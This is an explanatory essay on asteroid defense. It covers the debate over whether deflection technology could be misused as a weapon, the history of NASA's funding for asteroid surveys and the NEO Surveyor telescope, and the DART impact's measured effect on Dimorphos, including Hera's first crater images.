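The idea of using an asteroid as a weapon goes back at least to 1964, when Dandridge Cole and Donald Cox proposed capturing one as the ultimate deterrent. Sagan revived the idea as a warning. He debated Teller at a conference in Tucson in January 1993, and the organizer hoped the two would write a chapter together, but Teller refused. Sagan set out his argument instead with Steven Ostro, an asteroid researcher at JPL. Sagan and Ostro (1994), in *Long-Range Consequences Of Interplanetary Collisions*, complained that the Los Alamos workshop had gone on for three days without one clear statement that deflection might be dangerous. Their argument has five premises:

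1. Anyone who can push an asteroid off a collision course can push a harmless one onto it. This is harder, but not by orders of magnitude.
2. Suitable asteroids will be available. Of the roughly 100 known asteroids about 1 km wide, only about one a century passes close enough. There are probably 2,000 in all, so someone with a complete catalog might have to wait only a few years.
3. The technology will spread, and some of the people who get it may want to kill on a huge scale. Sagan and Ostro gave the example of Hitler, who in 1945 ordered the destruction of what his own people needed to survive.
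4. The chance that astronomers will discover a civilization-threatening asteroid on course for Earth in the 21st century is about 1 in 5,000.
5. A survey would probably find such an asteroid decades or centuries ahead, so people can wait until then to develop a way to deflect it.

Sagan and Ostro concluded that developing deflection early would add a danger while protecting almost nobody. Even unlikely misuse could outweigh the benefit. A natural impact risk of 1 in 5,000 per century is 1 in 500,000 per year. If the yearly chance of equally deadly misuse is higher than that, the world is worse off with deflection, even if it stops every natural impact. They did not estimate the chance of misuse, which they called unknown "but probably much higher" than the natural risk.

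The argument depends most on the fifth premise, which makes the benefit of building early close to zero. The premise is weakest for comets from the outer solar system, which give only months of warning. Sagan and Ostro admitted this, but thought a defense against comets was beyond civilization's means and would bring even worse risks. The premise is also weaker for smaller asteroids such as 2024 YR4, which astronomers found only eight years before its possible impact. Teller would have objected, fairly, that a first attempt at deflection might fail if nobody had practiced. But with decades of warning, engineers could practice after astronomers found the threat.

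### Aiming an asteroid

Surveys are the easiest part to defend, since a telescope cannot move an asteroid. Sagan and Ostro called Spaceguard a reasonable and cost-effective precaution. But their second premise implies that a survey would also produce a list of asteroids that someone could misuse if they were able to move them. Chapman recalls Sagan wondering aloud whether astronomers should look for asteroids at all.

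*Why we don't worry about asteroid weapons*, by Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving to charity, is the fullest reply. It argues that an asteroid would make a bad weapon for almost anyone because it is slow, hard to hide and usable only once. A large one would also harm the attacker's own country and allies. The reply cites researchers at the RAND Corporation, who found that someone willing to wait a month or two could routinely find asteroids able to do as much damage as a nuclear weapon. But the attack itself would take months at best, and countries with nuclear weapons already have something faster. One of the best candidates Sagan and Ostro knew of was an asteroid called 1991 OA, but a dictator who chose it in 1994 would have had to wait 76 years, until 2070, when about 60 megatons of explosives could turn it toward Earth.

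Aiming is also harder than deflecting because there are many ways to miss Earth and few to hit it. In a simplified calculation that ignores Earth's gravity, an asteroid heading for the center of Earth will miss if somebody shifts it sideways by a little more than Earth's radius, about 6,400 km. Any sideways direction works, and pushing too far does no harm. To make an asteroid that would pass at the Moon's distance hit Earth, somebody has to shift it 384,000 km, or 60 times as far, in the right direction. If the push is off by more than about 2%, the asteroid misses.

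On these numbers, Sagan and Ostro seem to have understated the difference. They could answer that an attacker would choose an asteroid that was already going to pass much closer than the Moon, and that a complete catalog would include more of those. But they also thought deflecting a large asteroid safely would take several explosions, with careful tracking after each one, because nobody can predict exactly how the asteroid will respond. An attacker would have to do the same over a long period and hope nobody noticed. Other countries that noticed and had the means could push the asteroid away again.

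Founders Pledge concedes that some people don't choose weapons sensibly. The Soviet Union made biological weapons of doubtful military use, and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo seems to have wanted to kill nearly everyone. But Founders Pledge argues that anyone able to move a large asteroid could make other weapons of mass destruction more cheaply. This argument is convincing as long as moving asteroids remains difficult and rare.

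Asteroids may not always be slow to arrive, because people have peaceful reasons to bring them closer. Hills was already considering putting them into orbit around Earth in *Capturing Asteroids into Bound Orbits Around the Earth* (1992), a Los Alamos research note drafted three weeks after the workshop. Others have suggested mining asteroids there for platinum. An asteroid in such an orbit would not take long to arrive, and Cole and Cox thought the one they discussed could come down within hours.

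A more immediate worry is that somebody might hijack a real deflection or a test. *Assessing the Risks of Dual-Use SSSB Deflection*, a version of the Founders Pledge analysis with added notes, considers this but argues that a system built only to push an asteroid away would be hard to convert into one that could hit a target. A deflection attempted in good faith could also fall short and move the point of impact from one country to another, so governments need to agree on who may attempt it.

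The political scientist Daniel Deudney wants to let only a consortium of leading states, staffed from their armed forces, map and move asteroids. In Open Forum's *Planet wars*, written before DART's impact, he warned that if the mission succeeded it would demonstrate a destructive power far beyond nuclear weapons. This goes too far, since nudging an asteroid does not show that anyone can aim one at a city. But he is right that governments haven't settled who would be in charge. Byers and Boley note a lack of high-level diplomacy on planetary defense, and Kendal, Kujawa and Lubin (2026), in *Enabling planetary defense*, write that 2024 YR4 showed the need for international agreements that are ready to use.

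### Telescope money

Astronomers stood to gain research funding from the campaign. In 1999 Times Higher Education called a detailed asteroid search "a useful wheeze for getting more cash into solar system studies", though the article took the danger seriously. The year before, some asteroid hunters had publicly praised Marsden's false alarm because it might bring them funding.

Astronomers as a group did not gain much. NASA paid for the searches mainly out of a grants program for planetary astronomy worth about $10 million a year. In 1998 the searches took $1.4 million to $1.8 million of that, leaving less for other research, such as studies of Saturn's moons. According to Chapman, many planetary astronomers thought the searches weren't basic research and didn't belong in the program. Chapman himself wasn't building a search telescope and had received no funding to study the hazard.

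The charge came up again in early 2026, while NASA was waiting for the White House's next budget request. Kelly Fast, NASA's planetary defense officer, had told a scientific conference in Phoenix that undiscovered asteroids kept her up at night. Nancy Chabot, who had led the DART mission at Johns Hopkins University, said that "we don't have another DART just lying around". Artvoice's *Asteroids Aren't New — But NASA's Budget Crisis Is* (2026) accused the scientists of frightening the public to protect their funding, and pointed out that the asteroids were no more dangerous than the week before.

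The timing is weak evidence because, as Artvoice acknowledges, the conference takes place every year and officials had been warning about funding gaps for years. Artvoice gives no sign that Fast or Chabot chose the date or said anything false. Chabot was open about wanting money, complaining that space agencies lacked the funding to keep a defense on standby. She also said that people could be in very good shape if they took the necessary steps, but the *New York Post* ran her remarks under a headline about having no way to stop thousands of city-killing asteroids. Artvoice has a better case against the newspapers, which it says reported the alarming quotes without mentioning the budget.

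### Whether the motive matters

A financial interest is a good reason to check a warning from a weapons laboratory, an astronomer or a company that builds AI, but it doesn't show that the warning is false. Wood's claim about small asteroids was wrong because they don't get through the atmosphere, not because of where he worked.

The astronomers' claim about large asteroids is harder to check because no one has lived through such an impact. But planetary scientists who wanted the same grants had the knowledge and the motive to expose an exaggeration. According to Chapman, they objected to where the money came from, not to the estimates of how often asteroids hit Earth. The astronomers also published estimates of expected deaths that fell steeply as the search went on, which they would probably not have done if they were inflating the danger to keep their funding.

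Self-interest better explains why the campaign continued for so many years with so little encouragement. Most people lose interest in a danger that never arrives, but an astronomer with an asteroid telescope or a physicist looking for a new use for his laboratory has a reason to keep bringing it up. Self-interest may also explain what each group wanted to build, and those proposals deserved more suspicion than the hazard did. Interceptors kept on launch pads and nuclear tests appealed mostly to people who worked on such things. The survey had wider support. Sagan backed it although he feared what might follow, and by early 1993 even Teller, who had arrived at Los Alamos supporting Wood, accepted that ground-based telescopes were a cost-effective way to begin.

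## The view that it succeeded because it asked for little

The telescope search that both Sagan and Teller supported was also one of the cheapest proposals. Its low cost may explain most of the campaign's success. Officials could pay for the search without giving up anything they cared about, so their support hardly depended on sympathy for victims nobody could identify.

The campaign's history allows a rough test of this view, because much the same advocates later asked for protection from smaller asteroids, which costs far more. If price decided the outcome, the cheap request should have succeeded and the expensive one should have stalled. That is mostly what happened, but some very cheap requests also failed, and the expensive one has recently done well.

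### A survey on borrowed telescopes

NASA never built the six-telescope network that Morrison's committee proposed in 1992. Instead it paid astronomers to refurbish little-used telescopes, as Landis and colleagues recount. One in Flagstaff, Arizona, had come from Ohio Wesleyan University. NASA worked with the Air Force on another project, on Maui. Fifteen ground-based telescopes have taken part in the search at some point since 1998.

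By the end of 2010, astronomers had found 90% of the near-Earth objects at least 1 km wide, about two years after NASA's ten-year deadline. The share had reached about 95% by July 2014, according to *NASA's Efforts to Identify Near-Earth Objects and Mitigate Hazards* (2014), an audit by the agency's Office of Inspector General. Judging by its yearly budgets, NASA spent roughly $50 million on the search from 1998 to 2010. That figure excludes whatever the Air Force had spent developing telescopes and detectors.

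Even here the low price can't be the whole explanation, though a higher one might well have stopped the survey. In 1995 Shoemaker's group asked for about $5 million a year, and NASA advised against it. Three years later NASA was spending $3 million a year on the same goal. The $2 million difference was trivial for an agency of that size, so the change was mainly in NASA's willingness to fund the work.

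### What looking achieved

As Morrison's committee had predicted, the survey greatly reduced the estimated risk, even though nobody deflected an asteroid. The calculation below uses the working figures of Morrison's committee and his co-authors, one global catastrophe every 500,000 years, killing 1.5 billion people. It assumes that undiscovered asteroids are exactly as dangerous as discovered ones.

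1. Before any search, the chance of such an impact in the coming century is 100 in 500,000, or 1 in 5,000. Expected deaths are 3,000 a year.
2. Astronomers find 90% of the asteroids, calculate their orbits and see that none will hit Earth in the next century. Those asteroids no longer add anything to the century's risk.
3. The other 10% carry a tenth of the original risk. The chance of an impact is now 1 in 50,000, and expected deaths are 300 a year.
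4. When astronomers have found 95%, the chance is 1 in 100,000 and expected deaths are 150 a year.

The assumption is wrong in ways that partly cancel out. Astronomers tend to find the biggest asteroids early, so the missing ones are smaller and less dangerous. But the survey did little about comets from the outer solar system. The starting rate is also uncertain. The NASA Office of Inspector General printed a NASA table that gives one impact per million years for objects over 1 km. Using that rate would halve all the numbers above but would not change the tenfold drop.

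The lower figure doesn't mean that the survey stopped any impacts. Suppose there are 50,000 planets like Earth, and large asteroids will hit ten of them this century. If each planet finds 90% of its asteroids, nine of the ten will get a warning. Only one of the planets without a warning will be hit, so people on those planets can rightly put their risk at about 1 in 50,000. But asteroids will still hit all ten planets unless the nine that got a warning act on it.

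### A harder target

The 140-meter goal, which Congress made law in 2005, required much more of the telescopes. A 140-meter asteroid has about a fiftieth of the surface area of a 1 km asteroid, so at the same distance it reflects about a fiftieth as much light. If both are equally far from the Sun, a telescope that can just detect the larger asteroid can detect the smaller one only when it is about seven times closer.

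In 2010 the National Academies committee described two ways to reach the goal by 2030. NASA should use an infrared space telescope together with telescopes on the ground if speed mattered most, or could use large ground telescopes alone if saving money mattered most. NASA could therefore meet the goal without a space telescope, but it would need more than old telescopes from Ohio Wesleyan.

An infrared telescope detects the heat given off by sun-warmed asteroids. This helps it find dark asteroids, which reflect little light. It also gives a better idea of an asteroid's size, because in visible light a small bright asteroid can look the same as a large dark one. The telescope has to be in space because Earth's atmosphere blocks much of the infrared. In space it can also search closer to the Sun and doesn't have to stop for daylight.

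The deadline passed in 2020 with fewer than half of the asteroids found. NASA estimated that it had found about 45% by April 2025, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025). The same report gives 24% for September 2014, although the inspector general had reported only about 10% at the time. The percentages depend on an estimate of how many of these asteroids exist, so a revised estimate could account for the difference.

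Going from 24% to 45% took more than ten years, a rate of about two percentage points a year. At that pace, NASA would reach 90% in about 2048. *ASD Funding for NEO Surveyor*, an appeal by the advocacy group Alliance for Space Development, cites an estimate by NASA's planetary defense office that it would take at least 30 more years.

### What each rise in spending followed

For five years after Congress set the 140-meter goal, NASA spent less on the search than on travel for its headquarters staff (Dreier 2019, *How NASA's Planetary Defense Budget Grew By More Than 4000%*). Casey Dreier is chief of space policy at The Planetary Society, which campaigns for space exploration and planetary defense. Most of the table below uses his figures. The 2024 figure comes from the society's *Day of Action Deep Prep*, a briefing for volunteers.

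The amounts are in millions of dollars, without adjustment for inflation. A fiscal year begins on October 1 of the year before.

| Fiscal year | Spending | What it followed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998–2001 | 3 to 4 a year | NASA doubled its search budget in 1998, after the false alarm | House hearings |
| 2002–2007 | About 4 a year | No rise after the law of 2005 | NASA Office of Inspector General |
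| 2008 | 3.3 | No rise | Dreier |
| 2009 | 3.7 | No real change | Dreier |
| 2010 | 5.8 | The White House had requested 3.8 | Dreier |
| 2011 | 7.8 | The White House requested 20.8, partly to find asteroids for astronauts to visit | Dreier |
| 2012 | 20.4 | Spending reached the level requested for 2011 | Dreier |
| 2013 | 20.5 | No real change | Dreier |
| 2014 | 40.5 | NASA planned to bring a small asteroid into orbit around the Moon | Dreier |
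| 2015 | 40 | No real change | Dreier |
| 2016 | 50 | 6.4 went to DART | Dreier |
| 2017 | 60 | Congress added money for DART | Dreier |
| 2018 | 76 | Congress added more for DART | Dreier |
| 2019 | 157 | DART became a full project and took 98 | Dreier |
| 2020 | About 160 (House proposal) | DART continued | Dreier |
| 2021–2022 | About 150 a year (NASA's 2019 plan) | DART neared launch and flew | Dreier |
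| 2023 | 135.5 | NASA gave its new space telescope about half of what it needed | NASA Office of Inspector General |
| 2024 | About 200 | The telescope's prospects improved | The Planetary Society |
| 2025 | 41 for the search program, plus the telescope | Work on the telescope continued | NASA Office of Inspector General |
| 2026 | 300 for the telescope alone | Congress gave more than the White House had requested | Kiraly (below) |

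The sources disagree about how much NASA spent in 2011. The inspector general's 2014 report gives $20 million, close to what the White House had requested, while Dreier gives $7.8 million as the actual figure.

Dreier traces two of the rises to NASA's plans for astronauts. The rises did not follow a fall in the price of the search or a new discovery about the danger. In 2009 a review called NASA's plan to return to the Moon unsustainable and suggested an asteroid as one alternative. The next budget request dropped the Moon program and asked for five times as much for the search, which would help find "destinations and resources for our exploration of the solar system". The request for 2014 doubled the amount because NASA wanted to capture a small asteroid and first had to find a suitable one. *NASA Asteroid Search Program Needs More Structure, Audit Finds*, a 2014 news report, also describes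 that increase as part of NASA's plans for asteroids.

The White House had already settled its budget request for 2014 when the asteroid exploded over Chelyabinsk, so at most the blast made Congress more willing to agree.

Another news report on the same audit, *NASA IG*, says the budget had grown to $20 million in response to direction from Congress. The dates fit Dreier's explanation better, since the law had been in force for five years and had brought the search almost no money. But his explanation isn't complete either, because the 2011 budget request also cited the National Academies' new report on what a larger budget could achieve. The scientists' work therefore still helped once NASA had its own use for asteroids.

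### Asking donors instead

The B612 Foundation, a private group whose founders included former astronauts, tried to avoid depending on NASA's priorities by asking donors to pay for Sentinel, an infrared space telescope that would search for asteroids. NASA agreed to provide technical advice. The foundation raised only a small fraction of the roughly $450 million it needed. In 2015 NASA ended the agreement because the project had missed its milestones, and nobody built the telescope.

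Donations to Sentinel fell far short of what it needed. This is some of the better evidence that price mattered, because people who cared about asteroids were free to pay for the mission, and no NASA manager could turn it down in favor of a mission to Mars. The evidence is still weak, because private donors rarely pay for anything this expensive in space, and some may have thought that defending Earth was the government's job.

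### NEO Surveyor

NASA's own infrared telescope took even longer to get started. Astronomers first proposed it, under the name NEOCam, in NASA's regular competition for solar system missions. They had to show that it would produce better science than its rivals, although its main purpose was to find dangerous asteroids, and NASA did not select it. The idea got help in 2019, when the National Academies endorsed it and NASA's administrator, Jim Bridenstine, supported it enthusiastically, according to the news article *Planetary Decadal Embraces Planetary Defense, Endorses NEO Surveyor*. NASA then decided to build the telescope as a planetary defense mission, now called NEO Surveyor.

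NASA agreed to build it, but then repeatedly gave the project less money than it needed. For 2021 the project didn't get the funding it had requested. For 2022 Congress provided $142 million, but according to the Alliance for Space Development, NASA did not let the project spend most of it. For 2023 NASA had expected the project to need $174.2 million but gave it $90 million. That shortfall came just after the planetary scientists' ten-year plan endorsed the mission.

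| | Estimate of May 2021 | Commitment of November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost | $896 million to $991 million | $1,595 million |
| Launch | February to June 2026 | No later than June 2028 |

The NASA Office of Inspector General blames the cost growth on the shortage of funds. Engineers put off work on the spacecraft to continue with the riskier instrument, and the new contracts with two suppliers cost $136 million more. The delays may not account for all of the growth, because the 2021 estimate was made before the preliminary design was finished, and such estimates are often too low.

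If the inspector general is mostly right, the telescope's cost is hard to separate from its low priority. NASA treated the telescope as something that could wait, and waiting made it more expensive. It was a $1 billion project when NASA started holding back the money, though by the end of 2022 a critic could fairly call it a $1.6 billion project.

The project has since kept to its new schedule, though with little room for error. In March 2025, it had no reserves left after managers allowed for known risks, and the fires near Los Angeles had delayed the telescope team. The Space Review reported from a House hearing that the launch might come as early as fall 2027, and gave the cost as $1.2 billion, not $1.6 billion. On October 26, 2026, NASA (2026) announced that the spacecraft's sunshade was ready. The formal commitment is still to launch by June 2028.

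NEO Surveyor has to find at least two-thirds of the potentially hazardous asteroids over 140 meters within five years, and NASA hopes to reach 90% in twelve. If it launches in late 2027 or 2028, it would reach 90% around 2040, twenty years after the deadline in the law.

### The cuts that missed asteroids

In May 2025 the White House proposed to cut NASA's budget for 2026 by 24% and its science budget by 47%. Planetary defense is part of the science budget, so Live Science's *US Representatives worry Trump's NASA budget plan* reported that members of the House worried the cuts would make dangerous asteroids harder to track. The White House still requested $266.3 million for NEO Surveyor, more than NASA had spent on all of planetary defense in any year up to 2024.

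The Planetary Society organized a campaign called Save NASA Science against the cuts. In January 2026 Congress passed a budget that reduced NASA science by only 1%, to $7.25 billion, and required NASA to spend at least the amounts Congress had set for each science division. Kiraly (2026), in *You just saved NASA's budget*, credits the tens of thousands of people who took part, but he is the Society's director of government relations and is describing his own campaign. The votes of 397 to 28 in the House and 82 to 15 in the Senate don't show whether he is right, because the bill also funded many agencies that have nothing to do with space.

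Planetary defense gained much less from the campaign than science as a whole did. Congress gave NEO Surveyor $300 million, $33.7 million more than requested, but nobody had proposed to cancel it. The White House did want to cancel OSIRIS-APEX, a spacecraft on its way to study Apophis, and Congress gave it $20 million. The mission's findings would be useful for planetary defense, though NASA pays for it from another part of the science budget.

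On April 3, 2026, the White House again proposed cutting NASA's budget. Its request for 2027 would cut the agency by 23% and its science by 46%. Dreier (2026), in *The FY 2027 NASA budget request*, counted 53 science missions that would probably end, but the request again funded NEO Surveyor. It also funded Dragonfly and the Roman telescope, and Dreier notes that all three missions were at the peak of their development and due to launch within about two years.

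That pattern suggests that the White House spared NEO Surveyor at least partly because engineers had almost finished it. It had been much easier to cut in 2022, when it cost less and existed mostly as a design. Governments therefore don't simply refuse to pay for protection from asteroids above a certain price.

### Priorities, and a smaller danger

Dreier's own explanation is that NASA paid for asteroid work when it served another of its goals. In *How NASA's Planetary Defense Budget Grew by More Than 4000%* (2023), he argues that once NASA's plans for astronauts had moved from asteroids back to the Moon, the agency cut funding for the NEO Surveyor telescope in 2022 and 2023 to favor unrelated exploration projects. The National Space Society similarly suspected, in *NASA's Planetary Defense Telescope (NEOSM) is Too Important to Cut*, that NASA was using the money to cover cost overruns on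 its largest missions. Dreier and the society were both lobbying for the telescope, so they had reason to present the cuts as a bad choice rather than a necessary one.

The inspector general was not promoting a telescope but came to much the same view. NASA's science managers mostly pay for exploration missions, whereas planetary defense is a public service. In 2023, planetary defense received $135.5 million, compared with $1,062.5 million for the planetary division's main flight program.

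Staffing is a good test of this view, because it costs so little. In 2014 a single official at NASA headquarters ran the asteroid program. By May 2025 the program had its own office, a much larger budget and a space telescope, but the office still had only one full-time civil servant. In September 2023 the office had proposed adding a deputy and an executive officer and giving its head a higher rank. By January 2025 NASA had not acted on the proposal. Another NASA office wrote a study of these problems but never released it, because it expected senior managers to object. Two salaries are too small an expense to explain NASA's inaction, so even a cheap request can fail if the people who decide would rather do other things.

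A more respectable reason for the delay is that smaller asteroids are less dangerous. In the rough calculation above, the 1-kilometer survey removed 2,700 of 3,000 expected deaths a year, for about $50 million. By 2010 the National Academies committee put the remaining risk from objects of all sizes at slightly under 100 deaths a year. NEO Surveyor costs about thirty times as much as the first survey and could remove, at most, less than a twentieth as many expected deaths. These ratios are approximate because the estimates rest on different assumptions, but the gap is very large. An official who cared about statistical victims as much as any astronomer might still have ranked the telescope below many other ways to save lives.

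Supporters of the telescope can answer that smaller impacts are much more likely than a global catastrophe, which a comparison of expected deaths doesn't show. The 2014 NASA table lists one impact every 5,000 years for objects over 140 meters, or a 1 in 50 chance per century. Byers and Boley's estimate of one every 30,000 years makes it 1 in 300. Even that is far above the 1 in 5,000 chance of a global catastrophe before the survey began. People might reasonably pay to rule out a smaller impact even if the expected number of deaths is low.

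The 140-meter goal was both more expensive and less urgent than the 1-kilometer goal, so comparing the two can't show whether cost or lack of urgency held back the 140-meter search. The changes in funding after 2010 are better evidence. The search budget rose tenfold in about five years while the danger stayed the same, and NASA later cut NEO Surveyor just after scientists had endorsed it. NASA's priorities explain these changes better than the price or the size of the danger does. Price mattered mostly because it determined how much support a project needed. A search costing a few million dollars a year could continue as a small part of the research budget with little support, but a space telescope needed the backing of powerful people at NASA or in Congress.

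NASA projects that planetary defense funding will fall sharply after fiscal 2027, when most of the work on NEO Surveyor will be over, and then stay flat. The projections include no new mission to follow NEO Surveyor. The budget would still be at that lower level in April 2029, when the asteroid Apophis will pass within 20,000 miles of Earth, close enough to see without a telescope.

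## How DART came to fly and what it showed

DART accounted for most of the 2019 jump in NASA's planetary defense budget. The Space Review calls it the agency's first mission devoted to planetary defense. DART was a kinetic impactor, a spacecraft that changes an asteroid's path by hitting it. It carried no bomb, so testing it avoided most of the controversy that Teller's plans had caused.

### From two spacecraft to one

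In the early 2000s, ESA studied a deflection test called Don Quijote. One spacecraft, Sancho, would orbit an asteroid and measure its path. Another, Hidalgo, would hit the asteroid while Sancho kept clear, and Sancho would measure the path again. ESA never built either spacecraft.

The National Academies committee advised in its 2010 report that if Congress wanted to pay for serious research on deflection, the first space mission should test a kinetic impactor. It gave Don Quijote as an example of such a mission.

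Around 2011, Andrew Cheng of the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory proposed a way to do the test with one spacecraft, by hitting the smaller member of a double asteroid. If a spacecraft changes the speed of a lone asteroid by a millimeter per second, astronomers may need years of observation to notice. But Dimorphos orbits its larger companion, Didymos, about every 12 hours. As Byers and Boley explain, the pair's brightness changes whenever one passes in front of the other, so telescopes on Earth can time the orbit before and after the impact.

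NASA planned to build the impactor, and ESA planned to build an orbiter to watch the collision from nearby. In December 2016, ESA's member states failed to fund the orbiter. DART could still go ahead because telescopes would measure the result, whereas Don Quijote had depended on its orbiter. In November 2019, the member states approved a replacement called Hera, which would inspect the asteroid years after the impact.

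By then NASA's Planetary Defense Coordination Office, opened in January 2016, was in charge of asteroid searches, official warnings and deflection work. DART was therefore a planetary defense project from the start, so unlike the space telescope NEOCam, it did not have to compete with science missions.

The scientists argued for a test mainly because nobody knew how well an impactor would work. When a spacecraft hits an asteroid, it throws rock out of the crater, and the recoil gives the asteroid an extra push, much as exhaust pushes a rocket. Simulations and laboratory experiments suggested that recoil could multiply the spacecraft's push by a factor of 1 to about 6. With a range that wide, an engineer planning a real deflection could not tell whether to send one spacecraft or several.

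There is little sign that the public demanded DART. Don Quijote, the National Academies report and Cheng's proposal all came before the Chelyabinsk blast of 2013, although the blast may have made funding easier to get. Scientists published an open letter supporting ESA's orbiter before the 2016 meeting, but the governments still didn't fund it. Congress added money for DART two years in a row, but NASA had already started the project. Public pressure explains the mission less well than a willing agency and expert advocates, including the laboratory that would build the spacecraft.

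DART cost about $325 million, including the launch. That is more than six times what NASA had spent on the whole 1-kilometer survey.

### How hard DART pushed

The change in an asteroid's speed equals the spacecraft's momentum, multiplied by the recoil factor and divided by the asteroid's mass:

change in speed = β × m × U / M

Here m is the spacecraft's mass, U is its speed relative to the asteroid, M is the asteroid's mass and β (beta) is the recoil factor. The ejected rock adds no momentum if β is 1, and as much as the spacecraft's own if β is 2. β could fall below 1, because shock waves may knock rock off the far side and push the asteroid the wrong way.

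*Momentum Transfer from the DART Mission Kinetic Impact on Asteroid Dimorphos* (Cheng, Agrusa and colleagues, 2023) gives the values needed for a simplified version of the calculation.

1. DART had a mass of 579.4 kg and hit at 6.14 km per second. Its momentum was about 3.56 million kilogram-meters per second.
2. Dimorphos measured about 177 by 174 by 116 meters, which gives a volume of about 1.87 million cubic meters. Nobody had measured its density. At 2,400 kg per cubic meter, the density of the pair as a whole, its mass would be about 4.5 billion kg.
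3. Dividing the momentum by the mass gives 0.79 mm per second, the change in speed without any recoil.
4. The actual change along the orbit was 2.70 mm per second, about 3.4 times as much. Cheng and colleagues allowed for the angles of the spacecraft and the ejected rock and got a recoil factor of 3.61.

The orbital period shows the same thing. DART hit Dimorphos almost head-on and slowed it, so it dropped into a smaller orbit that takes less time to complete. Dimorphos had been moving at about 177 mm per second, so the impact cut its speed by about 1.5%. For a small change in a nearly circular orbit, the period changes by about three times that percentage, so the original period of 11 hours and 55 minutes fell by about 4.6%, or about 33 minutes.

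Thomas, Naidu and Scheirich (2023), in *Orbital Period Change of Dimorphos Due to the DART Kinetic Impact*, reported a decrease of 33.0 minutes, with an uncertainty of 1 minute. The agreement only checks the arithmetic, because Cheng and colleagues calculated the 2.70 mm per second from the change in period. A better test is to compare the measured decrease with the one expected without recoil, which is slightly under 10 minutes based on Step 3 and about 7 in an earlier estimate that Thomas and colleagues cite. Recoil from the ejected rock clearly caused much of the change.

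### Why ten years may not be enough

A real threat would probably be a lone asteroid orbiting the Sun. Suppose one like Dimorphos is heading for the center of Earth, and a spacecraft changes the asteroid's speed by 2.70 mm per second ten years before impact. Multiplying that change by ten years gives a shift of only about 850 km.

The real shift is usually larger because the push also changes the time the asteroid takes to go around the Sun. It gets further ahead or behind on every orbit, so it reaches the meeting point when Earth isn't there. Byers and Boley give a rule of thumb: to move an asteroid by one Earth radius, about 6,400 km, its speed has to change by 35 mm per second divided by the number of years left before the impact. The figures below are rough calculations from that rule, and the true distances depend on the asteroid's orbit.

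| Years before impact | Change in speed needed to move it one Earth radius | Shift from a push of 2.70 mm per second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35 mm per second | 500 km |
| 5 | 7 mm per second | 2,500 km |
| 10 | 3.5 mm per second | 4,900 km |
| 20 | 1.75 mm per second | 9,800 km |

A push as strong as DART's, given ten years before impact, would shift the asteroid's path by about three-quarters of an Earth radius. That could turn a glancing blow into a miss, but an asteroid aimed at the center of Earth would still hit. The same push would probably be enough if given twenty years ahead, but with only one year left, engineers would need a push about 13 times as strong. So the astronomers' old argument for searching first still holds, even though engineers have now tested a deflection.

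### A lighter asteroid

The recoil factor of 3.61 depends on a guess about how dense Dimorphos is. Cheng and colleagues calculated that the factor could be as low as 2.2 if the density was 1,500 kg per cubic meter, or as high as 4.9 if it was 3,300. The lighter Dimorphos is, the more of its change in speed came from DART's own momentum rather than from recoil.

*The Dynamical State of the Didymos System* (2025) projected that the next improvement would come from Hera's measurements, but other researchers found two ways to estimate the density before Hera arrived.

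In *Direct detection of an asteroid's heliocentric deflection*, Makadia, Chesley and colleagues (2026) used radar and timed when the asteroids passed in front of distant stars to look for a change in the pair's path around the Sun. They found that DART had slowed the pair by 11.7 micrometers per second, which changed its 770-day orbit by a fraction of a second. NASA says this was the first time a human-made object had measurably altered a celestial body's path around the Sun. The change is tiny because Didymos and Dimorphos together have roughly 200 times the mass of Dimorphos alone. Even so, the slowdown shifts the pair's position by about 370 meters a year, according to Scientific American's *NASA changed an asteroid’s orbital path around the sun*.

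From these measurements, Makadia and colleagues estimated that Dimorphos has a density of about 1,540 kg per cubic meter, much less than the 2,600 they found for Didymos. The low density fits the view that Dimorphos is a rubble pile, a heap of loose rock held together by weak gravity. Their recoil factor for the pair's motion around the Sun was 2.0, with an uncertainty of 0.3.

*DART ejecta reveal the recoil momentum budget of a kinetic impact* (Song, Yu and colleagues, 2026) estimates the recoil from the ejected rock instead. The Italian satellite LICIACube photographed the debris within minutes of the impact, and the Hubble telescope followed it for weeks. The researchers adjusted a computer model until its simulated debris matched these pictures, then added up the momentum of all the particles. They got a recoil factor of 2.13 ± 0.19 and a density of about 1,435 kg per cubic meter for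 Dimorphos.

In one representative simulation, material thrown out faster than 1 meter per second made up only 4% of the ejected mass but provided 71% of the recoil. Particles with a radius under 3 cm made up nearly all of the visible debris but provided only 59% of the recoil. The brightness of the plume is therefore a poor measure of how well a deflection worked.

The study is a preprint, and a model with so many adjustable parts might match the pictures for the wrong reasons. But its results are close to those of Makadia and colleagues, who used different observations. If both are right, recoil added slightly more momentum than DART carried, rather than over two and a half times as much. This doesn't change how far DART moved Dimorphos, but it matters for the next asteroid. An engineer who planned a similar impact with a factor of 3.61 when the right one was 2.13 would overestimate the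 push by about 70%.

DART also had effects its planners were not aiming for. *A change of the rotation period of asteroid (65803) Didymos* (2026) attributes a change in the larger asteroid's spin to the impact. *High-Speed Boulders and the Debris Field in DART Ejecta* (2025) calculates that boulders thrown sideways could have tilted Dimorphos's orbit by about 0.85 degrees. Telescopes on Earth can't check this, but Hera should be able to.

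### Hera's first pictures

Hera launched on October 7, 2024, and reached the asteroids in November 2026. *ESA's Hera spacecraft captures images of asteroid impact crater* (Military & Aerospace Electronics, 2026) reports that Germany contributed about €130 million, or 37% of the funding. That implies a total of roughly €350 million, so Europe's part of the experiment cost about as much as DART.

On November 25 ESA released pictures showing a stadium-sized crater spanning the full width of Dimorphos. Scientists had disagreed about whether the impact had left a crater, changed the asteroid's shape or left it much as it was. Hera's principal investigator, Patrick Michel, said the answer was "all three at once" (IT-Online, *Hera reveals stadium-sized crater from controlled asteroid impact*, 2026). The side that DART hit is now flat, while the boulder fields elsewhere look as they did in 2022.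 Dimorphos is also tumbling. Hundreds of boulders a few meters across are orbiting in the system, and Hera's controllers have to allow for them as they bring the spacecraft closer.

Michael Kueppers, ESA's scientist for the mission, told Reuters he was surprised to see such a large crater without major changes on the opposite side. The Straits Times' *New images reveal crater on asteroid struck by DART spacecraft* (2026) reported his comments and the mission's next steps. Hera is due to come within 13 km of the pair in December and release two shoebox-sized satellites in January 2027. One carries a radar to look inside Dimorphos, and both are supposed to land on it at the end of their work.

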